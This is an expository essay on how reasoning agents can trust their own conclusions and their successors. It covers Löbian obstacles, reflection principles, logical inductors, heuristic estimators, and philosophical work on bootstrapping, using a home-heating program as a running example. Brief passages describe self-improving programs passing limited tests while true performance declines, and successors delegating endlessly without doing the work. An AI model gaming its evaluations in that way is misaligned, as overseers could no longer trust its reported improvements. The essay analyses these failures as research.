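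Every sentence follows from 0 = 1, so every sentence would be assertible, and the box rule would permit any action that any sentence would permit. The house program could run every heating schedule it can describe, including those that overload the boiler. It would never derive 0 = 1 itself, so checking its knowledge base for contradictions would find nothing. With the belief-to-knowledge rule, the same false axiom would make the theory inconsistent, which is easier to notice.

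A false premise about the house could have the same result. Suppose the program uses a wrong figure for the boiler's capacity to show that φ is assertible, and then observes an overload. By capture, "not φ" is assertible too, so a contradiction is assertible, and so is every other statement. A designer who uses the box rule with empirical premises therefore needs a way to withdraw them.

### Letting successors act

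The box rule solves the problem of the assistant but not that of the successor, which acts on its own judgement. Weaver proposes an extension that uses a counter. Each program i has a number κᵢ, and the numbers go down by one along the chain, so that κ₁ = κ₂ + 1, κ₂ = κ₃ + 1 and so on. Program i may act if it proves that its action makes G assertible κᵢ times over, meaning that "It is assertible that" stands κᵢ times in front of G. The first program can then justify switching on the second:

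1. If I switch on the second program, it will take some action.
2. It will have a proof that this action makes G assertible κ₂ times over.
3. By Theorem 3.1, what it has proved is assertible.
4. By capture, it is also assertible that the second program takes this action.
5. So it is assertible that G is assertible κ₂ times over. That makes κ₂ + 1 times, which is κ₁.

Trusting the successor adds one "It is assertible that", which the counter accounts for. All the programs use the same theory, so none has to be weaker than its predecessor.

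The chain never ends, but ordinary natural numbers can't go down by one forever. If κ₁ were 1,000, κ₁₀₀₂ would be negative. The theory is still consistent if the original one is, because a proof is finite and can mention only finitely many of the κs, for which large enough numbers always exist. Weaver suggests thinking of κ₁ as a very large, unspecified number. He describes this solution and the two that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had constructed as nonstandard, and doubts that the problem in its present form has a standard solution. He also assumes without proof that his two theorems carry over to the extended theory.

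A more practical worry is that nothing in the five steps requires any program to do the work. The second program can meet its own criterion by switching on the third, the third by switching on the fourth, and so on, and the house would keep getting colder even though each program had a valid proof that its action satisfied its licence. A designer would have to add a deadline, which would make the number of generations finite, so an ordinary sequence of theories might work just as well.

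### Keeping self-trust outside the logic

The blog post *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* argues that the problem comes from asking the agent to prove the wrong thing. The symbols of a logic L refer to things in the agent's environment only through a semantic map that the agent supplies. Whether L's theorems are true depends on this map, and the agent cannot determine that within L. The post gives the example of a chess program whose rules omit castling. Its deductions may follow those rules and still be wrong about a real game.

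The post concludes that every agent that acts on its reasoning already relies on a belief that L is sound under its map. This belief is metalogical, meaning that it is about L and is not a theorem of L. An agent with this belief can trust a proof in L from any source as much as its own, so it can leave proofs to others with more computing power. The agent should treat the belief as uncertain and test it. If a proved conclusion turns out to be false, the agent can change L, change the map, or use L in fewer situations.

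A commenter objects that this only produces a new system, L′, which is L plus the belief that L is sound. An agent that uses L′ can trust agents that use L, but not agents that also hold this belief, so it cannot trust itself. The commenter also asks what the agent does differently, since according to the post the belief does not enter its deductions. If the belief has no effect, it cannot solve the problem.

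The post's author replies that the first agent needs only proofs in L from the second and does not have to trust everything the second believes. The second agent could even hold an inconsistent extension of L, as long as it hands over a valid proof in L. Both agents may have L′ in the background, but they accept proofs only in L. The commenter answers that this restates the obstacle, because the agents still use a stronger logic than the one they endorse. The author agrees that it restates Löb's theorem but denies that this creates an obstacle.

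Suppose the first of the three programs acts on proofs in L′, and the second acts only on proofs in L. The first can approve the second, because L′ contains the belief that L is sound. The reply is right about this case, which is the one the author has in mind. But the second program cannot approve a third that uses all of L, because that would require the metalogical belief, and the second acts only on proofs in L. If the second program acts on proofs in L′ as well, the first can no longer approve it. So the proposal works for assistants and for one generation of successors, but the objection holds for longer chains.

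A commenter on *Seeking Collaborators*, a November 2024 post about research on tiling agents, suggests permanently fixing the "meta level" of a learning system and letting only the level below it become very powerful. The commenter thinks this might make it easier to show that the system will have desirable properties, and prefers this approach for projects that do not need unlimited self-improvement. The fixed level then depends on the designer's judgement, since the system never reviews it.

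### Comparing the three methods

Suppose an assistant reports a proof of φ, that the schedule never overloads the boiler. The methods differ in what the program may do with the report:

| Method | What the program may assert | What it may do | What it must assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection for an earlier theory | φ itself | Run the schedule and use φ as a premise | Everything the assistant's theory proves is true |
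| Assertibility | "φ is assertible", but not φ | Run the schedule under the box rule | The axioms of the base theory are true |
| Metalogical self-trust | That L proves φ, with φ as a conclusion about the boiler outside L | Run the schedule, and revise L or the map if the boiler overloads | L is sound under the current map |

Reflection suits a program that has to build on the assistant's results, since φ becomes an ordinary premise. With assertibility, the program can still draw consequences. If "The schedule is safe" and "If the schedule is safe, the house will be warm by six" are both assertible, so is "The house will be warm by six." But each conclusion keeps the prefix "it is assertible that", which marks it as not derived outright.

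Neither method specifies what the program should do when a conclusion turns out to be false. Metalogical self-trust addresses this, which makes it the most natural choice for a house with faulty sensors, but *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* gives no algorithm for the revisions. With reflection, the assumption in the last column is an axiom that the program can reason with. With assertibility, part of that assumption is built into the licence to act, so the designer has to get that part right in advance.

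### Testing successors instead of proving them good

A designer might give up on proofs and have the program test each proposed successor instead. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove a limit on this approach in *The Self-Improvement Problem*. They consider a gate, a procedure that always finishes and either accepts or rejects a proposed update. The ideal gate would accept an update exactly when the new program is better than the old one.

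No such gate exists, even for a very simple standard of "better". Let a program score 1 if it stops and outputs 1 on input 0, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the current program scores 0, and someone proposes a successor that runs the gate on itself, outputs 0 if the gate accepts it, and outputs 1 if the gate rejects it. If the gate accepts the successor, the successor scores 0 and is no better. If the gate rejects it, the successor scores 1 and is an improvement. Moser and colleagues show that letting the gate make random choices does not help, even if it need only be right with probability two thirds. The task is also impossible if the gate only has to pick one improvement from a list of proposals.

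They acknowledge that the first result is close to a classical theorem by Henry Rice, according to which no program can decide any non-trivial question about what other programs compute. The result is independent of the Löbian obstacle and applies to every gate that always finishes, however strong its theory, so adding reflection would not remove it. But the two kinds of error need not be equally bad. A gate that accepts only successors it can prove to be better, and rejects the rest when its time runs out, will miss some good ones but will never accept a bad one if its theory is sound.

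An ideal gate does become possible if the designer limits the length of each test and the number of proposals. The gate can then simulate every proposal up to the limit and compare the scores. Its verdicts are correct about these limited scores, which may differ from the true scores. Moser and colleagues construct a chain of updates in which each update raises the limited score and lowers the true one. A house program whose tests cover one simulated week could follow the same pattern if every new version kept the house a little warmer during that week in a way that made the boiler wear out a little sooner afterwards.

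## Self-trust in degrees of belief

An agent that can't prove that its conclusions are true may still think that most of them are. It can express this with credences, which run from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). In the graded version of the belief-to-knowledge rule, the agent infers from "my credence in φ is r" that it should give φ credence r. This premise may describe the agent's current credence or one it expects to have later.

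### Deferring to a future credence

In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a principle about future credences, which he called Reflection:

P₀(A | Pₜ(A) = r) = r

P₀ is the agent's credence today, Pₜ is its credence at a later time t, and the bar means "given that". Suppose nobody will touch the door of the house before tomorrow. According to Reflection, the program's credence today that the door is locked, given that it will be 90% sure of this tomorrow, should be 90%.

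Van Fraassen defended the principle with a Dutch book, a set of bets that each look fair to the agent at the time but together lose it money whatever happens. Suppose the program violates Reflection. Given that it will be 90% sure tomorrow, its credence today that the door is locked is only 70%. It also thinks there is a 50% chance that it will be 90% sure tomorrow. A bookmaker can exploit this as follows:

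1. Today he pays the program 70 cents for a ticket that pays him $1 if the door is locked. If the program turns out not to be 90% sure tomorrow, they cancel this bet and he gets his money back.
2. Today he also sells the program, for 10 cents, a ticket that pays it 20 cents if it is 90% sure tomorrow.
3. If the program is 90% sure tomorrow, he sells the $1 ticket back to it for 90 cents.

If the program is 90% sure tomorrow, it loses 20 cents on the $1 ticket and gains 10 cents on the second ticket. If it isn't, it loses the 10 cents it paid for the second ticket. It is 10 cents poorer either way, and the bookmaker doesn't need to know anything about the door.

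The philosopher David Christensen objected in 1991 that a bookmaker can do the same to a married couple who disagree. The bookmaker bets with each spouse at odds that spouse considers fair, and the couple loses money overall, but neither spouse is irrational. The Dutch book therefore shows that the program's credences today and tomorrow don't fit together, but not that today's credence is the one that should change.

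### Drugs, forgetting and a faulty classifier

Christensen's counterexample to Reflection involves a drug that makes people confident that they can fly. Someone about to take it may know that she will be 99% sure tomorrow that she can fly. Reflection would require her to be 99% sure today, although she knows that the drug produces this belief in people who can't fly. The drug gives her the belief without giving her evidence for it, like the pill that makes a planner believe it has saved the world.

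William Talbott gave a more ordinary counterexample in the same year, based on forgetting instead of a drug. Someone who has just eaten spaghetti is certain that she did, but knows that in a year she will have forgotten what she ate that evening. If she eats spaghetti one evening in ten, her credence that she ate it that evening will then be about 10%, but she should not lower her credence to 10% now.

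Neither case refutes a restricted principle, on which an agent should defer to a future credence if it is certain that it will reach that credence by learning something true and conditionalizing on it, without losing any information. An agent conditionalizes on E by setting its new credence in A to its old credence in A given E. Under these conditions, Reflection follows from the ordinary laws of probability. Suppose the agent will learn exactly one of several things, and some of them would bring its credence in A to r. Its current credence in A given any one of these is r, so its current credence in A given that it will learn one of these is also r.

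*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, illustrates this with a murder mystery. A reasoner who knows that tomorrow's evidence will convince her that Miss Scarlet is the murderer should believe it today. If she doesn't know what the evidence will show, her credence today is the average of her possible future credences, weighted by how likely she thinks each is.

The program in the Dutch book may have had a good reason to violate Reflection. Suppose that tomorrow it will run an image classifier on a picture of the door and become 90% sure of whatever the classifier reports. It knows from past records that each kind of report is right only 70% of the time.

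| | Classifier reports "locked" | Classifier reports "unlocked" |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of this report | 50% | 50% |
| Credence tomorrow that the door is locked | 90% | 10% |
| Correct credence today, given this report | 70% | 30% |

The difference can change what the program ought to do. Suppose that sending someone to check the door costs €10, and that leaving an unlocked door unchecked costs €50 on average. If the program is 90% sure that the door is locked, the expected cost of not checking is €5, so it doesn't send anyone. At 70%, the expected cost is €15, so it should send someone. The best remedy is to change tomorrow's procedure so that the program becomes only 70% sure. Reflection then holds, and the bookmaker can't exploit the program.

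An agent's present credence can equal the average of its expected future credences even though it knows that it will be overconfident whatever happens. The program, for example, has a credence of 50% today and expects to have a credence of either 90% or 10% tomorrow, with equal probability, which also averages to 50%.

### The probabilistic liar

The principle for present credences is P(A | P(A) = r) = r, with the same P throughout. This adds nothing for an agent that is always certain of its own credences, because conditioning on something it is already certain of doesn't change its credences. But an agent whose language contains self-referential sentences can't always be certain of its own credences.

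Gödel's method gives a sentence G that is equivalent to "my credence in G is below 0.5". Suppose the agent always knows for certain whether a given credence is below 0.5. If its credence in G is below 0.5, it is certain of this and therefore certain of G, so its credence in G is 1. If its credence in G is 0.5 or more, it is certain of that and therefore certain that G is false, so its credence in G is 0. Both cases are contradictory.

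A similar sentence about the future answers a question from the blog post *Trusting Yourself (Formally)*. The post describes an agent that might replace its deduction engine with a pseudo-random guesser to save energy, and asks what reason it could have not to. One reason would be that it considers itself well calibrated. The post defines this as follows. For every sentence A, time T and number p, the agent compares two statements:

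- S1: "At time T, I give A credence p."
- S2: "At time T, I give A credence p, and A is true."

The agent considers itself well calibrated if its credence in S2 is always p times its credence in S1. When p is 1, the agent is therefore certain that, if it is certain of A at time T, then A is true. The post tentatively argues that the proof of Löb's theorem would then make the agent certain of A. It asks whether the agent could avoid this by allowing a small error, so that its credence in S2 is between p − 0.01 and p + 0.01 times its credence in S1.

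This tolerance is not enough for a sentence equivalent to "at time T, my credence in this sentence will be below 0.5". The exact value of that future credence determines whether the sentence is true. If the credence will be 0.3, the sentence is true, so on that supposition the agent should give it credence 1, not something close to 0.3. If the credence will be 0.8, the sentence is false, and the agent should give it credence 0. The agent could avoid this conflict only by giving every exact value probability zero, which a program with finitely many possible credences can't do. Van Fraassen's principle fails for the same sentence, even if the agent takes no drugs and forgets nothing.

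### Knowing a credence to within any margin

In 2013 Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász showed that an agent can have almost exact knowledge of its own credences. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls their result a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem. A language of this kind can't contain its own truth predicate, but it can contain a symbol P for the probabilities of its own sentences. These probabilities satisfy the following principle for every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b:

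If a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

The interval is open, so it excludes its endpoints. An agent whose credence is exactly 0.5 is therefore certain that its credence is between 0.49 and 0.51, and between 0.4999 and 0.5001, but it need not be certain that its credence is at least 0.5. This removes the contradiction for G. A credence in G below 0.5 would still make the agent certain of G, and one above 0.5 would make it certain that G is false, so its credence in G must be exactly 0.5. But the agent can't tell whether this credence is exactly 0.5 or slightly above or below, so it also gives credence 0.5 to "my credence in G is below 0.5".

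The proof starts with a consistent theory T that does not mention P. It considers only coherent assignments of probabilities. An assignment is coherent if one could obtain it by spreading a total weight of 1 over the ways things might be and taking P(φ) to be the weight of those in which φ is true. In outline:

1. Collect all the coherent assignments that give every axiom of T probability 1. Any mixture of two of them is also in the collection, and so is any limit of them.
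2. For each assignment P, find the assignments Q that describe it correctly. This means that whenever P(φ) lies strictly between a and b, Q gives probability 1 to "a < P(φ) < b".
3. At least one such Q exists, because T does not mention P and one can therefore interpret the symbol as referring to P's actual values. Mixtures of such assignments also describe P correctly.
4. Correct description carries over to limits. Suppose assignments P₁, P₂ and so on approach P, and assignments Q₁, Q₂ and so on, which describe them correctly, approach Q. If P(φ) lies strictly between a and b, then so does Pₙ(φ) from some n on. From then on Qₙ gives this statement probability 1, and so does Q.
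5. By a version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, some assignment is among those that describe it correctly. It therefore describes itself correctly.

Step 4 needs open intervals. The numbers 0.49, 0.499 and so on are all below 0.5, but they approach 0.5, which isn't.

The proof shows that such an assignment exists but does not show how to compute it. If T contains Peano arithmetic, no program can compute it. A program that could approximate P could answer every sentence in finite time, with "yes" for every provable sentence and "no" for every refutable one, which is known to be impossible.

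The agent also can't be certain that it satisfies the principle. If it were certain, it could go through the argument about G and conclude that its credence in G is exactly 0.5. It would then infer that G is false, so its credence in G would be 0 instead of 0.5.

Even without these difficulties, the principle would not give the house program a rule for acting on its conclusions, because it makes an agent right only about its own credences, not about the world. If T contains a false statement about the boiler's capacity, the agent is certain of that statement and correctly reports its certainty.

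*How to express self-referential probability* instead adapts the philosopher Saul Kripke's theory of truth. The resulting theory may leave the probability of a sentence like G unsettled, implying only that it lies somewhere from 0 to 1. It also uses a truth predicate to state how an agent's credences relate to its credences about those credences, much as Gorbow did for knowledge.

### How logical inductors trust themselves

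A program can compute a logical inductor, unlike the 2013 assignment. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, explain logical inductors with a stock market. A share in φ pays $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise, and the inductor's credence in φ on day n is the price at which it will buy or sell shares that day. The prices form a logical inductor if, roughly, no trading strategy that a fast program can compute earns unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

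For each day n, let Gₙ be equivalent to "on day n, my credence in Gₙ is below 0.5". If the price of Gₙ on day n is below 50 cents, a share will pay $1, so traders want to buy. If the price is above 50 cents, the share is worthless, so they want to sell. Traders must adjust their orders continuously as the price changes, so they can't switch from buying to selling at exactly 50 cents. *Logical Induction* proves that the price approaches 50 cents so closely that traders can't tell which side it will fall on. For ordinary sentences, the inductor's credences about its own credences become accurate over time.

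The inductor also comes to trust its future credences. One theorem states that its credence today approaches the credence that it expects, on average, to have later. This alone would not rule out the overconfident classifier, whose averages were correct, but the self-trust theorem is stronger. Let φₙ be the sentence the inductor considers on day n, and let f(n) be a later day:

Eₙ(φₙ × w) ≳ p × Eₙ(w)

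Eₙ is the inductor's expected value on day n, and φₙ counts as 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. The weight w depends on the inductor's credence in φₙ on day f(n). It is 0 if that credence is p or less, rises steadily as the credence goes from p to p + δ, and is 1 above that. For example, if p is 0.9 and δ is 0.02, a future credence of 0.91 has weight 0.5 and 0.95 has weight 1. Dividing both sides by Eₙ(w) shows that the theorem roughly means the inductor is at least about 90% sure of φₙ now, given that it will later be more than 90% sure of it.

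The classifier program fails this test. With p = 0.85 and δ = 0.02, a credence of 0.9 has full weight. There is a 50% chance that the program will be 90% sure tomorrow that the door is locked. If it is, there is a 70% chance that it will be right. The left side is 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35, which is less than the right side, 0.85 × 0.5 = 0.425. A logical inductor can't go on forever expecting itself to be overconfident in this way.

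A sharp threshold would make the theorem false. Suppose φₙ is equivalent to "on day f(n), my credence in φₙ will be below 0.5". Given that the credence will be 0.5 or more, φₙ is false, so the inductor should give it credence 0, not 0.5. The future credence will be extremely close to 0.5. With the gradual threshold, if p is 0.5 and δ is 0.01, its weight is therefore close to 0, and so are both sides of the inequality. If p is 0.49 instead, it has full weight, and the inductor's present credence of about 0.5 is high enough. So an inductor defers to its future credence if it learns that this credence will be extremely close to 0.5, but not if it learns that it will be exactly 0.5.

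### What the theorem does not promise

The sign ≳ means that, for any margin of error, there is some day after which the left side never falls short of the right by more than that margin. The theorem gives no bound on how long this takes, because the definition of a logical inductor rules out only unlimited profits, and traders can make only a limited profit from a finite number of bad prices. So even on day one billion, the inductor may be as overconfident as the classifier program.

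The theorem also concerns infinite sequences of sentences, one for each day, that a fast program can list. So it gives no guarantee to the house program deciding tonight whether to trust tomorrow's credence that the boiler is safe.

Reasonable credences can also look badly wrong for a long time. In an example from *Logical Induction*, sentences come in groups of 1, 10, 100 and so on. The sentences in each group are either all true or all false, depending on a digit of π that is too hard to compute in time. The inductor should give each sentence credence 0.5, but the next billion may all turn out to be true. The errors are not independent, as with the 100 beliefs that came from a single sensor.

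Logical inductors gain a kind of trust in their own proof system that Löb's theorem rules out for PA. Take any computable function f, however fast it grows. By day n, an inductor that learns from PA's proofs is nearly certain that PA has no proof of a contradiction with f(n) or fewer symbols, and its doubt shrinks towards zero as n increases. But its credence that PA is consistent approaches a number strictly between 0 and 1, because PA can neither prove nor disprove its own consistency.

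The same result holds for any consistent theory with a mechanical list of axioms, including theories stronger than PA. *Logical Induction* notes that this is unimpressive on its own, since a program could assume that every theory is consistent until it finds a contradiction. But an inductor also learns to distrust inconsistent theories, often long before it could find the contradiction. If the house program had a successor with a stronger theory, believing that theory consistent would be only a first step towards trusting the successor, because a consistent theory can still prove false statements about the boiler. *Embedded Agency* (2019) still lists trust in more intelligent agents as an open problem.

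Uncertainty alone also does not prevent bad decisions like the self-driving car's. *Embedded Agency* discusses a partial remedy, which is to make the agent take every available action with some small probability so that it eventually learns what each one does. This is reasonable for choosing a route, but less so if an action might overload the boiler.

### Arguments that can be withdrawn

A proof settles a question permanently, but mathematicians also use arguments that new information can overturn. A number near N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" are independent, both are true with probability about 1/(ln N)², which implies there are infinitely many such pairs. But the same reasoning also implies there are infinitely many pairs of primes x and x + 1. We have to abandon that conclusion once we notice that one of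 any two consecutive numbers is even.

In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) propose a program, called a heuristic estimator, that would weigh such arguments. Given a statement and a set of arguments, it would return a best guess, which could change whenever someone supplied another argument.

They suggest that such an estimator might be able to trust itself in a way that a proof system can't. If it learns that some argument would raise its estimate of a quantity, it could raise the estimate without having seen the argument. This step, from "some argument would convince me of φ" to more confidence in φ, is a revisable version of the belief-to-knowledge rule.

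Christiano and colleagues think Löb's theorem does not seem to rule this out. The theorem applies only to a system that proves "if A is provable, then A". The estimator would treat the existence of an argument as a reason to believe its conclusion, but would not have to give high probability to any such conditional.

An estimator of this kind might be able to conclude that its own axioms are consistent. Their example uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory:

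1. ZFC proves that for every finite set of its axioms, there is a proof in ZFC that the set is consistent.
2. Because the estimator is persuaded by the existence of a proof, it considers each of these sets almost certainly consistent.
3. There are only countably many of these sets, so it is almost certain that all of them are consistent.
4. A proof of a contradiction could use only finitely many axioms, so ZFC is almost certainly consistent.

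The estimator could thus infer "all are true" from "each has a proof", which the program could not do in the third boiler case. It would withdraw the conclusion if someone found a contradiction.

Christiano and colleagues describe this part of their paper as speculation and advise most readers to skip it. They list six properties that a good estimator should have, including that its estimates respect proofs and don't change when someone repeats an argument. They knew of no estimator with all six, so they could not test the suggestion.

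A valid argument can also make an estimate worse. Suppose A, B and C are each either +1 or −1, and the estimator has no other information about them, so it estimates their sum as 0. A proof that A is +1 raises the estimate to 1. If B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, so the proof has moved the estimate in the wrong direction. Christiano and colleagues accept that someone who looks for misleading arguments will usually find them. An estimator that is told only that a persuasive argument exists would therefore need to account for how the argument was chosen, just as the house program must account for how often its classifier is right.

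In *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024), Christiano, Neyman and Xu, with Jacob Hilton and Andrea Lincoln, proposed the related condition that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. They found obstacles to building an accurate estimator even for two specific problems. Their condition concerns errors in estimates based on arguments the estimator has already been given, so it does not test whether the estimator can safely rely on arguments it has not been given.

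## Whether trust in one's own reasoning can justify a belief

An agent with credences can discount its opinions according to how often they have been right. It then treats its own belief that p as evidence about p, like a reading on a dial. Philosophers disagree about whether one's own belief can be a reason of this kind. Much of their discussion starts from the opposite inference, from p to "I believe that p".

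### From the world to the mind

In 1982 the philosopher Gareth Evans suggested a way that people know what they believe. If someone asks me whether I think there will be a third world war, I consider the same things I would if asked whether there will be one. I think about armies and treaties, and do not examine my own mind. *Eyes Directed Outwards*, by Conlan, Merlo and Wright, begins with this remark. It reviews a book by Alex Byrne, who built a theory of self-knowledge on Evans's idea. Philosophers call the idea transparency, because people answer the question about the belief by considering the question about the world.

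Byrne's *Knowing What I Want* states the method as a rule called BEL: "If p, believe that you believe that p." Following BEL leads to a true belief because nobody can reason from p without believing p, and believing p is enough to make the conclusion true. BEL looks like a bad rule because it resembles "If p, believe that Pam believes that p," which would mostly produce false beliefs. For example, a coin in my pocket is no sign that my colleague Pam believes there is one.

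This holds even when p is false. In one of Byrne's examples, Jim sees Pam come in with a wet umbrella and believes that it is raining, although the rain stopped an hour ago. If he then concludes that he believes it is raining, his conclusion is true. Byrne therefore calls BEL strongly self-verifying, meaning that anyone who even tries to follow it forms a true belief about what she believes.

In *Inferential Justification and the Transparency of Belief*, Barnett agrees that inferring "I believe that p" from p reliably leads to true conclusions but denies that it justifies them. Unless someone is an expert who always knows about coming rain, the fact that it will rain is poor evidence that she believes it will. Unlike ordinary inference, the step also fails under supposition. Someone who supposes that it will rain can infer that the tennis match will be cancelled, but not that she believes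 it will rain. In *Introspection and Evidence*, Byrne counts only what a person knows as her evidence, and he accepts the surprising consequence that when p is false, she learns that she believes p "by inference from no evidence at all".

Other critics doubt that the method always finds an existing belief. Gertler (2011), in *Self-knowledge and the transparency of belief*, points out that considering whether p may create a new belief instead of revealing an old one. Vidal (2019), in *El autoconocimiento de las creencias*, describes a self-deceived person who reasons her way to "I believe that p" without coming to believe p.

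### What the converse guarantees

Written in Byrne's style, the belief-to-knowledge rule is "If you believe that p, believe that p." Using it also guarantees that something is true, but that something is the premise:

| Rule | What must be true once someone has tried to follow it |
|---|---|
| If p, believe that you believe p | The conclusion: you believe p |
| If p, believe that Pam believes p | Neither the premise nor the conclusion |
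| If the clouds are dark grey, believe that it will rain soon | Neither the premise nor the conclusion |
| If you believe p, believe p | The premise: you now believe p |

The rule can make a wrong report true, as with the house program's outdated log entry, but it doesn't move the bolt. BEL is reliable on any subject because of how inference works. The belief-to-knowledge rule leads reliably to truths only if the agent's beliefs on the subject are already mostly true.

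Some thoughts about one's own mind are self-verifying. Bernecker (2025), in *Remembering Memory*, discusses what the philosopher Tyler Burge calls cogito-like judgements, such as "I am now thinking that water is wet". Making this judgement requires thinking that water is wet, so the judgement is true whenever anyone makes it. Bernecker notes that this works only when the judgement and the thought it describes occur at the same time. Self-verification therefore doesn't support "I believed at ten that the door was locked", and even in the present tense it guarantees only that the thought occurs.

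### Moore's paradox

The step from "I believe p" to p can still feel compulsory. G. E. Moore observed that it is absurd to assert "It is raining, but I do not believe that it is raining", although such a sentence is often true of someone. An ideal agent that satisfies axioms 4 and D can't believe a sentence of this form:

1. Suppose the agent believes "p, and I do not believe p".
2. It then believes p, and it also believes that it does not believe p.
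3. By axiom 4, since it believes p, it believes that it believes p.
4. It now believes both Bp and ¬Bp, which violates D.

People don't always satisfy axiom 4. In Byrne's example, Pam has her new officemate's name on the tip of her tongue. She believes that his name is Andy, since she recalls it later on the train, but while she is struggling to recall it, she isn't in a position to know that she believes this.

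"I believe that p, but p is false" sounds absurd. Someone who concludes that she believes p but declines to accept p seems close to asserting that sentence, so accepting p can look like her only option.

An agent who believes "I believe that p" has options other than concluding p. Suppose a program derives "I believe the door is locked" from its log, and a technician then reports that the sensor has been stuck since the morning. The program could accept that the door is locked, conclude that the log is out of date, or drop the belief that the door is locked. Any of these would make its attitudes coherent. Moore's paradox rules out a combination of attitudes without showing which one to give up, and here the technician's report counts against the belief that the door is locked.

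### Counting the same evidence twice

The rule would have better support if "I believe p" were good evidence for p. Another person's belief is often good evidence. If Pam usually gets train times right, her belief that the train leaves at six gives Jim a reason to go to the station at six. But Pam already has the timetable, so her belief adds nothing to her own evidence.

Suppose the door sensor is right 90% of the time, and the program initially considers "locked" and "unlocked" equally likely. After the sensor reads "locked", the program's credence that the door is locked should be 90%. The program always believes what the sensor shows, so after that reading it would believe the door was locked whether or not it was. Noticing the belief should therefore leave its credence at 90%. If the program instead treated its belief as a second, independent reading that is right 90% of the time, the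 odds that the door is locked would go from 9:1 to 81:1, and its credence would rise to almost 99%. It could then count its increased confidence as a third reading.

### Bootstrapping

The philosopher Jonathan Vogel described a similar mistake in 2000. Roxanne believes whatever her car's fuel gauge shows. The gauge is in fact reliable, but she has no justification for thinking so. Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, sets out how she reasons each time she looks at it:

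1. The gauge reads "full".
2. The tank is full.
3. So the gauge is right on this occasion.

After many readings, she concludes that the gauge has always been right and is therefore reliable. She has never checked it against a dipstick, and she would have reached the same conclusion about a gauge that gave random readings.

Step 2 has the same effect as the belief-to-knowledge rule would. Roxanne can establish that the gauge reads "full" by looking at it, and that she believes the tank is full by reflecting on her own mind. The reading and the belief always agree because she got the belief from the gauge. The rule lets her move from "the gauge agrees with what I believe" to "the gauge agrees with the tank", and only the second bears on whether the gauge works.

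Vogel used the example against reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Roxanne's gauge and her eyesight are both reliable, so on this view each of her daily beliefs is justified, and her final conclusion seems to be justified too. Forbidding the generalisation from many readings doesn't solve the problem, because in Titelbaum's variant Roxanne knows that the gauge is either always right or always wrong, so she can deduce her conclusion from a single reading.

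Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that many other theories also make knowledge too easy to get. He thought the problem arises whenever a theory lets a source justify beliefs before one has any justification for thinking the source reliable. But requiring that justification first also causes trouble, which Cohen presents as a dilemma about perception in *Bootstrapping, Defeasible Reasoning, and A Priori Justification* (2010). It seems that we can't trust our senses unless we are justified in believing they are reliable, and that we can't become justified in believing this without trusting our senses. Titelbaum reports James Van Cleve's argument that any theory that rules out bootstrapping leads to scepticism.

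Titelbaum himself faults Roxanne's procedure for being a "no-lose investigation". She knows in advance that it can't count against the gauge, so it shouldn't count in the gauge's favour either. He compares her to a king who wants to know whether a jester is a ladies' man. The king orders the jester to tell stories of his conquests, true ones if he has any and convincing inventions if he doesn't. The king will hear the same sort of stories either way, so he learns nothing from them, even if they all happen to be true.

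Douven and Kelp (2013), in *Proper bootstrapping*, think that rejecting all such reasoning would go too far, and that fairly modest restrictions are enough to block the argument against reliabilism. Barnett (2013), in *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, traces the mistake to the first day. Roxanne had no justification for trusting the gauge, so she should not have believed that the tank was full, and nothing she built on this belief could be justified either. On this account, a designer should worry as soon as the house program stores its first unchecked reading, before it tries to draw any conclusion about its sensor.

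### Asking a source about itself

William Alston named the general problem epistemic circularity in the 1980s. Someone who argues that perception is reliable by citing thousands of accurate perceptions must rely on perception to establish those premises. The argument isn't circular in the ordinary sense, because its conclusion isn't one of its premises. Alston held that such an argument can still justify its conclusion if the source it relies on is in fact reliable. He also saw that this achieves little, since someone who trusts a crystal ball can use the ball to confirm its own record.

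A person can also ask a source whether it is reliable. Barnett imagines an island where half the inhabitants are knights, who always answer correctly, and half are fools, who answer at random. If a visitor asks one islander whether another is a knight and he says yes, she should be 75% sure, because islanders' answers are right three quarters of the time on average. If she asks whether he is a knight himself and he says yes, she should be only 67% sure, because every knight and half the fools would say yes.

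His claim about himself is still some evidence, since she began at 50%. But such a claim may be no evidence at all if the source could be systematically wrong. Suppose a source is equally likely to be always right, right half the time, or never right, and it answers "yes" when asked whether it is always right. A source that is never right would also answer "yes". The three probabilities become 40%, 20% and 40%, and the source's expected reliability stays at one half.

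In the eighteenth century, Thomas Reid wrote that using reasoning to prove that reasoning is trustworthy is as ridiculous as settling whether a man is honest by asking him. Barnett thinks the comparison may fail, because a person's own faculties may differ from an outside source such as a gauge or a witness. If she is entitled to rely on her faculties without first showing that they are reliable, she is also entitled to use them to examine themselves. This would help the house program only if its sensor counts as one of its faculties, but the sensor seems much more like Roxanne's gauge.

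### When the grounds are forgotten

Once an agent has lost its original evidence for a belief, the best evidence it has left may be that it formed the belief. In *Is Memory Merely Testimony from One's Former Self?*, Barnett describes a detective who works out from his clues that Professor Plum committed a murder. The detective later tells the chief of police that it was Plum but no longer remembers the clues. Years afterwards he has forgotten the conclusion too, and finds it written in his old diary.

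When he speaks to the chief, the detective still has his original belief. Barnett holds that the clues still determine whether that belief is justified, even though the detective can't list them. When the detective reads the diary, he is in the same position as the chief. He learns that someone, in this case his former self, concluded that it was Plum. Whether he should now believe it depends on what he knows about how good a detective he used to be.

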